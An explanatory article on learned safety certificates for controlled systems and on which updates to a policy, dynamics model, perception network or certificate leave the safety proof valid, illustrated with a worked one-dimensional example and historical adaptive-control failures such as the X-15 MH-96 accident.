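# Whether learned safety certificates remain valid after a model is updated or fine-tuned

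## What is a learned safety certificate, and what does it prove?

A learned safety certificate is a function, usually a neural network, that engineers fit to data and use to prove that a controlled system, such as a drone or a robot arm, never enters a dangerous state. The function assigns a number to every state the system can be in. If those numbers meet a few conditions, the system is safe for all future time, and nobody has to simulate every path it might take. Lyapunov functions, an early kind of certificate that proves a system settles down, date from the late 1800s. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) says that finding a certificate for a complicated machine used to take "a good deal of intuition and luck". Engineers have since trained neural networks as certificates for quadrotors flying through propeller turbulence and for groups of more than 1,000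 agents.

The proof behind a certificate applies to a particular system. If the controller is retrained or a new obstacle appears in the robot's path, the old proof may no longer apply, even if the new system is safe. Whether the proof can be adapted to the new system depends on exactly which conditions it established.

### The barrier conditions

A *state* is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment: for a car, perhaps its position, heading and speed. A *policy*, written π and often itself a neural network, picks an action u in each state. The *dynamics*, written f, give the next state from the present state and action, so the whole system runs by repeating one rule: next state = f(x, π(x)). The designer also marks out the initial states, where the system may start, and an *unsafe set* that it must never reach, such as every position inside a wall. What the designer wants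 is a *safe set*: a set of states that contains no unsafe state and that the system, once inside, never leaves. (Usage varies. Many papers call everything outside the unsafe set "safe", including states from which a crash is already unavoidable.)

A *barrier certificate* delivers such a set for one fixed policy. In the version that Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, use, it is a function B that meets three conditions for some constant λ between 0 and 1:

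- B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state x;
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x;
- B(next state) ≤ λ·B(x) for every state x outside the unsafe set.

The argument that these imply safety takes two lines:

1. A path starts with B ≤ 0, and whenever B(x) ≤ 0 the third condition gives B(next state) ≤ λ·B(x) ≤ 0, so B stays at or below zero at every later step.
2. Every unsafe state has B > 0, so the path never reaches one.

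The states with B ≤ 0 therefore form a safe set. Nearly all the difficulty is in the third condition. It involves only one step of the system, so it can be checked at any given state, but it has to hold at every state in the region, and there are infinitely many when the quantities are continuous. If B fails a condition, it is not a certificate, but the system could still be safe and another function might prove it.

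The constant λ sets how fast B may approach zero. At a state with B = −0.5, λ = 0.9 lets B rise to −0.45 at the next step, while λ = 1 allows no rise. Where B is positive but the state is not yet unsafe, a smaller λ requires B to fall further in one step. Chen, Molu and Fazlyab (2024) point out in *Verification-Aided Learning of Neural Network Barrier Functions with Termination Guarantees* that λ = 0 would force the system to jump into the safe set in a single step from anywhere in its workspace, which they consider overly conservative.

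### An example to check by hand

Let the state be a single number x that becomes x + 0.1u at each step. The policy u = −x pushes x towards zero. The system starts with |x| ≤ 0.5 and must never reach |x| ≥ 1. Let B(x) = |x| − 0.8 and λ = 0.9.

- On the initial states, |x| ≤ 0.5 gives B(x) ≤ −0.3.
- On the unsafe states, |x| ≥ 1 gives B(x) ≥ 0.2.
- The next state is 0.9x, so B(next x) = 0.9|x| − 0.8, while 0.9·B(x) = 0.9|x| − 0.72. The left side is smaller by 0.08, whatever x is.

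So B is a valid certificate, and |x| ≤ 0.8 is a safe set. The 0.08 is a margin for later updates to the system. If an update shifts the next state by up to 0.08 in either direction, B also shifts by at most 0.08, and the third condition still holds.

Any threshold c with 0.5 ≤ c < 1 could be used instead of 0.8 and would give a valid certificate, with a margin of 0.1c in the third condition. Setting c = 0.99 gives a larger safe set and a margin of 0.099, but B is then only 0.01 on the edge of the unsafe set, so a small error in locating that edge would break the second condition.

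Many systems run in continuous time and have no next step, so the third condition instead constrains the rate at which B changes along a trajectory. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) requires that rate to be negative wherever B = 0 and does not constrain it elsewhere, because B cannot go from negative to positive along a continuous path without crossing zero. Some authors reverse the sign, so that B ≥ 0 is the safe side.

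### Control barrier functions and safety filters

A *control barrier function* certifies that every state in the safe set has at least one safe action, regardless of which policy proposes the actions. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) states the condition for continuous time and bounded actions. In discrete time, the condition is that for each x in the safe set, some available action u satisfies B(f(x, u)) ≤ λ·B(x).

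The function from the example also passes this test. Doing nothing (u = 0) leaves x unchanged, and |x| − 0.8 ≤ 0.9|x| − 0.72 holds exactly when |x| ≤ 0.8. More usefully, the inequality separates allowed actions from forbidden ones. For x between 0 and 0.8, it requires u ≤ 0.8 − x, along with a lower limit on u that keeps the system from moving too far left. The system may push right with a force of up to 0.8 at x = 0, up to 0.3 at x = 0.5, and not at all at x = 0.8.

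A *safety filter* enforces this inequality while the system runs. It passes on the policy's proposed action if that action satisfies the inequality, and otherwise substitutes the nearest action that does. If a policy proposes u = 1 at x = 0.5, the filter sends u = 0.3 instead. When the action enters the dynamics linearly, finding the nearest allowed action is a small quadratic program that a computer can solve at every control step. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* describes filters of this type for policies that nobody has proved stable or safe.

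The survey *Physical AI* (2026) divides a filter into a monitor, which evaluates the proposed command, and an intervention mechanism, which replaces it. According to the survey, the filter needs fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, corrective actions that the machine can carry out, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails, as well as correct optimisation. Control barrier functions are one way to build a filter. *Safety with Agency* (2025), on AI-assisted motor racing, also lists reachability, predictive control and Lyapunov methods.

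Lyapunov functions and reachability values are closely related to barrier functions. A *Lyapunov function* is zero at a target state, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every trajectory, so it proves that the system settles at the target. In the example, |x| is a Lyapunov function because |0.9x| is less than |x| unless x is zero. Subtracting 0.8 from it gave B. In general, if some level of a Lyapunov function separates the initial states from the unsafe ones, subtracting that level gives a barrier function. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies*, object that proving safety through stability is usually conservative, meaning that it forbids some safe behaviour. A patrolling drone, for example, can be safe without settling at any one state.

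A *reachability value* measures how unsafe the system will get from a given state if the controller acts as well as it can against the worst possible disturbance. Its level sets also mark out safe sets. Traditional methods compute it by solving a partial differential equation on a grid over the whole state space. This becomes infeasible as the number of dimensions grows, so researchers now train neural networks to approximate these values too.

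### Fitting a network and looking for counterexamples

To fit a certificate, researchers sample many states and train the network on a loss that adds up violations of the conditions. The loss increases when B is positive at an initial state, is non-positive at an unsafe state, or rises too fast from one moment to the next. Nobody has to label the data by hand, because the loss is computed from the conditions. Researchers can train the policy at the same time, on the same loss.

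Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2021) did this in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* for a car that has to follow a straight line while staying within five units of it. The steering policy had five hidden neurons and the barrier network had ten, and initial training took about 26 seconds. They then passed both networks to a solver, a program that searches the entire region for a state that violates a condition. They first trained with no safety margin and increased the margin whenever the check failed. The car's certificate passed once they required the third condition to hold with a margin of 0.01 at the sampled points near the boundary, and that check took about eight seconds.

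Learned certificates can be trained and checked in a loop called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes this loop as an exchange between a learner, which guesses a certificate from finitely many points, and a verifier, which tests the guess over the whole domain. The verifier is typically an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, software that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. It receives the negation of the certificate's conditions, so any solution is a state where at least one condition fails. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the certificate is valid. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to the training data and trains again.

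Retraining on one counterexample can make the certificate fail somewhere else, and Chen and colleagues warn that the loop of retraining and checking may never end. Their remedy is to eventually freeze the other layers of the network and adjust only the last one. The valid choices for the last layer then form a convex set, and each counterexample rules out some of the remaining choices. The search finds a valid choice in finitely many rounds, but only if the frozen layers allow one.

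Verification is usually the more computationally demanding half of the work. In 2022 Dawson and colleagues knew of no effective method for verifying certificate networks with more than about 100 neurons, but Vertovec and colleagues have since verified larger ones. Their method bounds the network and its gradient between linear functions over small regions of the state space, and splits any region where the bounds are too loose to determine whether the certificate's conditions hold. On an old consumer graphics card, they verified a network with two layers of 64 neurons in 1.66 seconds, compared with 635 seconds for the SMT solver dReal. A network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons took them 145 seconds, and dReal timed out on it. But another network with two layers of 64 neurons, for a different control problem, took 2,147 seconds and about three million regions, so the difficulty of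 the dynamics evidently matters at least as much as the size of the network.

### Low loss, statistical bounds and proofs

Papers use the word "certificate" for functions supported by very different levels of evidence. The weakest evidence is a low training loss. Even a loss of zero normally shows only that the conditions hold at the sampled states, and the function may violate them between those states.

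Some losses provide weaker evidence than that. Jin and colleagues first defined an exact loss based on the worst violation anywhere in each set. An exact loss of zero would amount to a proof. Because finding the worst violation takes a lot of computation, they trained on sample averages instead. They average before applying the penalty, so a violation at one sampled state can be canceled out by states that satisfy the condition by a wide margin. They acknowledge that minimizing the sampled loss may not bring the exact loss to zero.

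A statistical bound limits the probability that a certificate fails on cases outside the sample. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) fits a certificate to trajectories recorded from randomly drawn starting states. It proves that, with confidence at least 1 − β, a new trajectory has at most probability ε of violating the certificate's conditions. If β = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, that probability is at most 1%, unless the original sample was unrepresentative in a way that happens at most once in a thousand draws. The method doesn't need a complete model of the dynamics, which helps with machines that nobody can describe exactly, but it does need limits on how sharply the dynamics and the certificate can vary. It also assumes that new trajectories come from the same distribution as the sampled ones, and it doesn't identify which trajectories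 would violate the conditions.

A proof covers every state in the region. The simplest kind checks a grid of points and uses a limit on how fast the condition can change between them. In the one-dimensional example, B changes by at most 1 per unit of x, so the gap between the two sides of the third condition changes by at most 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 per unit. If the condition holds with a margin of 0.08 at a checked point, it also holds at every point within 0.08/1.8, or about 0.044, of it. Twenty-three evenly spaced checks therefore prove the third condition for all |x| ≤ 1. The same spacing in six dimensions would take 23⁶ checks, about 148 million, which is why researchers are interested in solvers and in bounds that adapt to the problem. These methods are *sound*, meaning they never accept a false claim, though they may reject true ones.

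A single procedure can also do both the training and the proof. Kranzlmüller and colleagues pass whole sets of states through the network instead of single points, and compute the loss from a bound on the worst value that any state in the set could produce, so a loss of zero proves that the certificate is valid. On each of 13 benchmark systems with two to nine dimensions, their method succeeded from all ten random initialisations. FOSSIL, a tool built on the counterexample loop, succeeded in 70% of runs on the six-dimensional linear system and 80% on the eight-dimensional one. However, these results come from very small networks with architectures chosen to suit each benchmark, and on one nonlinear system a single-layer network never produced a valid certificate.

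Even a proof that covers all states applies only to f, the equation used to model the machine, which leaves out sensor error, delays and gusts of wind unless the designer included them. For certificates that are not fully verified, Dawson and colleagues suggest a real-time monitor that tracks how B changes as the system runs and triggers a fail-safe mode as soon as the condition fails. The monitor detects a certificate failure when it happens but doesn't rule it out beforehand, and it helps only if the fail-safe mode can still avoid the danger at that point.

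### Learned checks on language models

Some researchers want to bring safety filters to language models. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes a hypothetical conversation filter that would amend an assistant's advice in advance, for example to specify a microwave-safe bowl. But nobody has an equation for how a conversation unfolds or a formula that picks out its unsafe states, so the barrier conditions cannot be applied. A more modest learned check is the *activation probe*, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal states and flags a condition such as a harmful request. Developers fit a probe to one model, much as engineers fit a barrier certificate to one system. They then often change the model by *fine-tuning*, which is further training that alters its weights or adds a small trained adapter. A probe has a measured accuracy on a set of test examples but no proof, so it may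 be wrong on some inputs, ordinary or adversarial, even before any fine-tuning.

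## Which updates invalidate a certificate, and which leave it valid?

An update can break a barrier condition only if that condition depends on what changed. We call the three conditions the *start condition* (on the initial states), the *separation condition* (on the unsafe states) and the *step condition* (on how B changes in one step from any state outside the unsafe set).

The policy and the dynamics affect only the step condition, while B appears in all three conditions. For a control barrier function, even the step condition does not depend on a particular policy, because it requires only that a suitable action exist.

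| What changes | Barrier certificate for one policy | Control barrier function with a filter |
|---|---|---|
| The policy | The step condition can fail. | No condition can fail. |
| The real dynamics | The step condition can fail. | The step condition can fail, and the filter predicts next states wrongly. |
| The learned model of the dynamics (same machine) | No condition fails on the machine, but nobody has yet proved anything about the new model. | The filter can pass unsafe actions if the new model's error exceeds the proof's allowance. |
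| The unsafe set | Separation fails if a new unsafe state has B ≤ 0. | Separation fails in the same case, and the filter may let the system into the new unsafe states. |
| The certificate network | Any of the three conditions can fail. | Any of the three can fail, and the filter then judges actions by a faulty function. |

The real dynamics can change without any update. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone, where a payload or wind can compromise a guarantee derived from the original model. A margin in the step condition absorbs small changes of this kind.

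Retraining the learned model of the dynamics, by contrast, doesn't change the machine. If engineers proved the conditions for the old model and allowed for its error, their proof still covers the machine after retraining. Engineers might find from the new data that the old model's error was larger than the allowance, but in that case the certificate was never proved for the machine. Retraining is more likely to affect a filter, which typically uses the model at every step to predict where an action leads. *A Control Barrier Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection-to-State Safety* (2020) derives a direct relationship between the error in such a model and how far the safety guarantee degrades.

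Whether a change to the unsafe set invalidates a certificate depends on where the new obstacle is. In the running example, B(x) = |x| − 0.8, the system starts with |x| ≤ 0.5, and the policy is u = −x. A new wall at |x| = 0.9 leaves the certificate valid, because B is already positive there. A wall at |x| = 0.7 violates the separation condition, because B(0.7) = −0.1. The system still never reaches that wall, and lowering the threshold in B from 0.8 to 0.6 makes the certificate valid again. But a filter built on the old B would be dangerous, because it would let an aggressive policy move the system past 0.7 toward 0.8. Lv and colleagues point out that the policy can also fail, because it wasn't trained to avoid the new obstacle. They repair the certificate only around the obstacle.

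Removing an obstacle can also invalidate a certificate, because the step condition then has to hold in the space the obstacle occupied. This can happen even though the system is no less safe than before.

Retraining the certificate network puts all three conditions in doubt. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025) lists insufficient data, a mismatched loss and imperfect optimisation as sources of error that can invalidate a learned function. Small changes are tolerable if the old certificate met the conditions with enough margin. If the new function differs from B by at most Δ everywhere, the left side of the step condition can rise by Δ and the right side can fall by λΔ, so a margin of (1 + λ)Δ is enough. With λ = 0.9 and a margin of 0.08, Δ can be up to about 0.042. The start and separation conditions have margins of 0.3 and 0.2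 in the example, so they also hold.

### How far can a policy change?

The same kind of argument gives a test for policy updates. Suppose the step condition holds with margin m, meaning that B(next state) ≤ λ·B(x) − m for the old policy. Let L_B be a limit on how much B changes per unit of change in the state, and L_u a limit on how much the next state changes per unit of change in the action. (These limits are called Lipschitz constants.) If the new policy's action differs from the old one by at most ε in every state outside the unsafe set, then:

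1. The new next state is within L_u·ε of the old one.
2. B at the new next state is therefore at most L_B·L_u·ε higher.
3. So B(new next state) ≤ λ·B(x) − m + L_B·L_u·ε.

The step condition still holds if L_B·L_u·ε ≤ m. The start and separation conditions don't involve the policy, so the whole certificate remains valid.

In the example, L_B = 1, L_u = 0.1 and m = 0.08, which gives ε ≤ 0.8. This tolerance is large compared with the old policy's actions, which never exceed 1 in the region, because one unit of action moves the state by only a tenth of a unit per step. A stronger motor or a longer time step would increase L_u and reduce the tolerance.

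The test limits how much the model's actions can change, but fine-tuning changes its weights, and a small change to the weights can produce a large change of action in some state. The change in action, ε, therefore has to be bounded over all states. *ReluDiff* (2020) notes that comparing the two networks on samples can't establish such a bound. It introduces a tool that takes two similar networks, a region of inputs and a proposed bound, and tries to prove that the outputs never differ by more than the bound within that region.

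The method tracks the difference between the networks layer by layer instead of bounding each network separately. For example, suppose two networks compute 10x and 10.1x for x between −1 and 1. Separate bounds put the outputs within ±10 and ±10.1, so the difference could be as large as 20.1. Tracking the difference directly gives 0.1x, which is at most 0.1 in size.

*NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, 2020) tightened these bounds. The tool VeryDiff, from *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024), verified about 35 times as many equivalence properties as the verifier Marabou on one family of handwritten-digit networks. Much of this work aims to check that a compressed network matches the original. The same tools could compare a control policy before and after fine-tuning, but results on digit classifiers are weak evidence of how well they would do. An alternative is to verify a whole region of weights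 before fine-tuning starts.

A policy that narrowly fails the margin test may still keep the system safe. If the shortfall is s = L_B·L_u·ε − m, then B(next state) ≤ λ·B(x) + s, so a system that starts with B ≤ 0 never exceeds B = s/(1 − λ). With ε = 0.9 in the example, s is 0.01 and B stays below 0.1, so |x| stays below 0.9. The system may leave the old safe set, but it stays within a slightly larger one that contains no unsafe state.

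Cosner, Yue and Ames (2022), in *End-to-End Imitation Learning with Safety Guarantees using Control Barrier Functions*, prove a related result for continuous time. Their learned policy imitates an expert controller that is safe with a robustness margin. If the imitation is close enough, a system that starts in an enlarged version of the expert's safe set stays there under the learned policy. The enlargement grows with the imitation error and with the gaps between training states. The conditions apply only at or near the boundary of the safe set, since a trajectory must cross it to leave. The enlarged set can include unsafe states if the designer left too little room between them and the original set.

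### Four updates to the example

Suppose fine-tuning replaces u = −x with u = +0.5x, which pushes away from zero. The next state is now 1.05x. The step condition becomes 1.05|x| − 0.8 ≤ 0.9|x| − 0.72, which fails once |x| exceeds about 0.533, so the certificate is invalid. The system is also unsafe, because if it starts at 0.5, it leaves the old safe set at step 10 and reaches the unsafe set at step 15.

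The step condition already fails on the third step, so anyone checking it would have 12 steps of warning. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) presents a monitor based on this idea, which reports violations of the certificate's conditions separately from violations of safety.

Suppose the new policy does nothing, so u = 0 and the state never changes. The step condition fails for |x| between 0.8 and 1, because B is positive there and must shrink, but it stays constant. B with λ = 0.9 is therefore no longer a valid certificate. The system is still safe, because it starts within 0.5 of zero and stays where it started. It is easy to recertify by keeping B and setting λ to 1. The result also depends on how the step condition is defined. Yu and colleagues require it only inside the safe set, and under that definition u = 0 would have passed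 even with λ = 0.9.

The policy u = −3x pushes towards zero three times as hard as the original. Its actions differ from the old ones by up to 2, far above the 0.8 that the margin test permits. But the certificate is still valid, with more margin than before, because the next state is 0.7x and 0.7|x| − 0.8 is below 0.9|x| − 0.72 for every x. The policy fails the test because the test measures only the size of a change, not its direction. The test is sound, so passing it proves that the certificate is still valid, but after a failure engineers should check the step condition itself before discarding the certificate.

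The last update uses u = +0.5x again, but with a safety filter added. For positive x, the filter allows only u ≤ 0.8 − x. At x = 0.7 the policy outputs 0.35 and the filter reduces it to 0.1, so the next state is 0.71. From |x| ≈ 0.533 onwards, the filter intervenes at every step, and each step closes only a tenth of the remaining distance to 0.8, so |x| approaches 0.8 but never passes it. The filtered actions differ from the original u = −x by at most 0.8, so the policy and filter together pass the margin test exactly.

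### Invalid certificates and unsafe systems

The u = 0 case from the toy example also occurs in larger experiments. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied systems with random disturbances, where the certificate requires B not to rise on average. They started from a valid certificate and added a new disturbance from step 100 onwards. A solver found a definite counterexample, so the certificate was no longer valid. Their monitor raised an alarm in 47.27% of a million simulated trajectories, but none of those trajectories left the safe region.

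On another system, the certificate was invalid from the start because training on samples had left it wrong in places. The alarm rate was nearly the same, at 46.69%, but 42.88% of the trajectories became unsafe. An engineer could not have told from the alarm rate alone which of the two systems was in danger.

In the harmless case, Cao and colleagues retrained only the barrier function, which stopped the alarms without changing how the system behaved. In the dangerous case, they also retrained the policy, and the share of unsafe trajectories fell to 0.04%.

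An invalid certificate is a reason to check the system, and usually to be cautious until the check is done. Treating every invalid certificate as a failure would lead engineers to discard many harmless updates, but it is worse to assume that a record of safe runs after an update restores the proof.

### Why a filter tolerates policy updates

A filter protects the system under any policy because it checks each proposed action, regardless of how the policy chose it. The control barrier function therefore remains valid when developers fine-tune the policy, replace it, or let it learn continuously.

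*State-Action Control Barrier Functions* (He, Shi et al., 2026) tests the same filters on three quite different controllers for a simulated pendulum between elastic walls: a network trained to imitate a predictive controller, a controller derived from approximate dynamic programming, and a standard linear controller. None could guarantee safety by itself. In tests from 551 starting states near the edge of the safe set, suitable filters made the controllers considerably safer.

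This freedom lasts only while the dynamics, sensing, action limits and filter stay as certified. Suppose the machine in the example picks up a load, and the next state becomes 1.05x + 0.1u. A filter that still uses the old dynamics will allow u = 0 at x = 0.8, and the system will drift out to 0.84. A filter with the correct dynamics will require u ≤ −0.4 at that point. The control barrier function remains valid if the motor can deliver 0.4. If wear has reduced the motor's limit to 0.3, no filter can find a safe action there.

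The filter's own errors matter too, and He and colleagues show how to allow for them. Their network predicts B(next state) directly from a state and an action. Suppose its error is at most Δ, and every state in the safe set has some action that brings B down to −m or lower. The filter accepts an action if the network's prediction is at most −m + Δ. The good action always passes, because its true value is at most −m and the error adds at most Δ. Any other action that passes has a true value of at most −m + 2Δ. If the model of the dynamics is also wrong by up to κ in the next state, B can be higher by another L_B·κ. So the system stays in the safe set if m ≥ 2Δ + L_B·κ.

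In the running example with actions limited to |u| ≤ 1, the worst case is x = 0.8, where full braking brings B down to −0.1, so m = 0.1. A network error of 0.03 would allow an error of 0.04 in the dynamics. A retrained certificate network or new dynamics model whose errors stay within this margin needs no new proof of the control barrier function, though somebody still has to establish the error bounds.

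Even with a margin, He and colleagues kept almost all, but not all, of the pendulum's trajectories inside the safe set. They attribute the failures with the more complicated version of their network mainly to the optimiser, which sometimes returned poor solutions while the system was running. The theorem assumes that the filter finds an acceptable action whenever one exists.

Jin and colleagues raise a different worry about barrier functions learned separately from any policy. Some methods for learning them amount to training a classifier that separates safe states from unsafe ones, and the result may fail once a policy is included. The objection is fair, but it applies to unchecked functions. The policy can change freely only after someone has verified that every state in the safe set has a safe action within the machine's limits.

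### When the perception network is retrained

Many robots use a perception network to estimate their state from camera images or laser scans instead of measuring it directly. Developers often retrain these networks, and whether retraining counts as a policy update depends on the kind of certificate.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a perception module turns sensor signals into an observation and a controller turns the observation into an action. For a barrier certificate, the two together are the policy, so the margin test covers both. In the example, u = −x becomes u = −(estimate of x). If the estimate is off by at most 0.8, the action changes by at most 0.8 and the certificate remains valid.

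A filter is much more sensitive because it computes its limits from the estimate. Suppose the policy is again +0.5 times the estimate and the perception network's estimate is 0.25 too low. The filter then stops the system near a true position of 1.05, inside the unsafe set, instead of near 0.8, even though the dynamics, the policy and B are unchanged. If the filter subtracts 0.25 from its limit on u, developers can retrain the perception network freely as long as its error is at most 0.25.

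*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) develops the general version, in which the allowance grows with the perception error and the size of the action. The paper tests it on a simulated Segway that estimated its position and tilt from camera images, using a model trained on 800 labelled pictures. With an ordinary filter, the Segway left its safe set in a run where the estimation error peaked at 0.183. With the robust filter, which allowed for an error of 0.2, it stayed inside, even though the error peaked at 0.201, slightly above the range the guarantee covers.

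The error bound applies only to one trained network and its training data. In the simplified error model that Dean and colleagues use, part of the bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training examples near the current state. If a new training set has a quarter as many examples near the edge of the safe set, that part of the bound doubles there, regardless of how the average error changes.

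Research on image classifiers gives another reason to distrust averages. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines a *negative flip* as an input that the old model classified correctly and the new model gets wrong. If the old model misclassifies 50 of 1,000 images and the new one misclassifies 40, all 40 could be new mistakes. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes the same kind of regression in robustness to attack. Developers can train models to reduce these flips. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) does this by distilling from the old model, among others. But a lower flip rate is still an average, and the filter needs a bound on the worst error.

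Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, show how badly a filter can perform when that bound is wrong. They trained a perception network for a small simulated race car on round obstacles, and an ordinary filter avoided all such obstacles. With larger squares, triangles and stars, the car collided in 18% of 1,000 runs. For a four-legged robot, the collision rate rose from 2% to 97% when the obstacle was a cube in simulated fog. They changed only the sensor inputs, but a retrained network could make equally large errors on familiar scenes.

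To fix this, they widen the allowance whenever an uncertainty score is high, which eliminated the collisions in both simulations. They calibrate the width on one network's errors and scores, so a retrained network would need a new calibration. In the race-car version that reached its goal most often, the allowance covered the true distance to the obstacle only about 21% of the time. The method therefore avoided collisions in these experiments but has not been proven to prevent them.

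A *perception contract* separates the safety proof from the network more cleanly. It specifies a range of outputs that the perception module may produce in each state, and engineers prove safety for every output in that range. After retraining, they only need to check that the new network stays within the contract. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies the method to vision-based aircraft landing, with flight-control systems of 6 and 12 dimensions. However, it builds the contract from sampled data, and states that this makes sense only if deployment conditions follow the same distribution as the samples. A retrained network could therefore pass the check and still break the contract in weather that the samples didn't cover.

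## What has gone wrong when adaptive or learned controllers changed?

The failures of learned certificates described so far, such as the race car that hit unfamiliar obstacles, happened in simulation. Adaptive control has a longer record, including a fatal accident. An *adaptive controller* adjusts its own parameters while the machine runs, so its policy keeps changing without anyone checking each new version.

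Three cases are especially relevant: the loss of an X-15 aircraft, a mathematical counterexample from the 1980s, and NASA's tests of a neural network that learned during flight. The first two involve adaptive control and the third involves a learned controller, but none involves a learned certificate. They therefore provide little evidence of how often outdated certificates cause accidents, but they show how a safety argument for a changing controller can fail.

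### The loss of the third X-15

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. It reached altitudes as high as 354,200 feet, where there is almost no air for the control surfaces to push against. The third X-15 carried the MH-96, a control system that adjusted its own *gain*, which is how strongly it moved the control surfaces to correct an error in the aircraft's rotation.

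The right gain depends on the density of the air. Suppose the policy in the running example is u = −Kx, where K is the gain. The next state is then (1 − 0.1K)x. With K = 15, the next state is −0.5x, so the system overshoots zero but settles there over time. In thicker air, the same control movement has more effect. If each unit of action moves the state by 0.2 instead of 0.1, the next state is −2x, and the swings double at every step. The *critical gain*, above which the swings grow, falls from 20 to 10.

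NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the MH-96 searched for the critical gain by raising the gain until the control loop began to oscillate slightly, and lowering it if the oscillation exceeded a preset size. The designers did not need to know the aerodynamics accurately in advance. The system also tolerated some changes to the aircraft, such as new wing-tip pods and half an inch of experimental coating on one side of the tail.

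This method works only if the oscillation shows up in the signal that the gain changer measures. NASA explains how a large or rapid command from the pilot could defeat it:

1. The command saturated the electronics, which masked the small oscillation.
2. The gain changer therefore raised the gain past its critical value.
3. The control loop became unstable, and the oscillation grew until the actuators reached their maximum speed.
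4. From then on, the oscillation sustained itself.

The same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so saturation in one axis could remove all control in the other. On two flights, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

The fatal flight on 15 November 1967 began to go wrong for a different reason. In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr trace the first fault to an experimental probe on the right wingtip. A minute after launch, its motor began arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. The pilot, Michael Adams, reported malfunction lights, but ground control kept telling him the flight looked good. The aircraft drifted off its heading and went into a spin.

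Adams reported the spin at 10:34:01, and the aircraft came out of it 29 seconds later in an inverted dive. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 began to oscillate, driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds later, and Adams was killed.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the electrical disturbance triggered the accident. They blame management for not requiring environmental tests of the probe, and the aircraft's design and ground control for not alerting Adams to the danger. They think the flight could very likely have been recovered if ground control had aborted it when the malfunctions appeared. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) also describes a combination of electrical, instrument and flight-control failures that the design of the displays made worse.

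The adaptive gains caused the oscillations whose loads destroyed the aircraft after it had come out of the spin, but they did not start the accident. Barshi and colleagues think Adams could probably have prevented those oscillations by disengaging the MH-96 when he switched to manual control, as the procedure required. The evidence suggests that he forgot to do so under an extremely high workload.

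Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, give the adaptive gains a larger role in the crash. They simulated the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface, and the MH-96 could not compensate. The simulation reproduced the drift in heading, the dive and the oscillating gains. A modern adaptive controller with a stability proof completed the manoeuvre under the same simulated conditions.

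But Dydek and colleagues assumed the 80% loss. They worked without recorded data from the crash, and their simulated aircraft never recovered from its spin, though the real one did. They also tested the new controller on a loss of control effectiveness, the fault they had designed it to handle. The simulation shows one way the MH-96 could have failed, but it is weak support for their claim that today's controllers would have completed every X-15 flight safely.

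*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. The adaptive controller, the MH-96, had flown 65 times, and NASA's models predicted 100,000 hours between functional failures of its electronics. That figure did not cover the final oscillation, which could happen with every component working.

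### A stability proof that left out fast dynamics

The MH-96 had no mathematical proof of stability. By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved several newer adaptive algorithms stable. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) showed that these proofs depended on an assumption that real machines don't satisfy.

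The algorithms compare the machine with a *reference model*, which specifies how the machine should respond. Let e be the difference between the machine's measured output and the reference model's output. The controller multiplies measured signals w, such as the output and the command, by adjustable gains k. In the simplest algorithm, each gain changes at a rate proportional to w·e, so the gain adds up the product of its signal and the error over time.

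The proofs assume that the designer knows the machine's *relative degree*, which is roughly the number of successive lags between an action and its effect on the output. Real machines always have extra fast lags that the model omits. These hardly matter for slow movements, but at a high enough frequency a correction arrives half a cycle late and pushes the wrong way.

The simulated machine of Rohrs and colleagues had one main lag and two fast ones. With the main lag alone, it would be stable under any amount of corrective feedback. A standard stability calculation with all three lags shows that a fixed feedback gain above about 17 makes it unstable. The gain started at 0.65, so there was apparently plenty of room. But a small persistent disturbance, even a constant sensor offset, can use all of it up:

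1. The disturbance adds to the measured output, so it enters both w and e.
2. The product w·e then doesn't average out to zero. If the command is to stay at zero, for example, w and e both equal the measured output, and their product is a square, which is never negative.
3. The feedback gain therefore keeps moving in the same direction. Stronger feedback reduces the error but never eliminates it, so the gain never stops growing.
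4. Eventually the gain exceeds the limit that the fast lags impose, and the machine becomes unstable.

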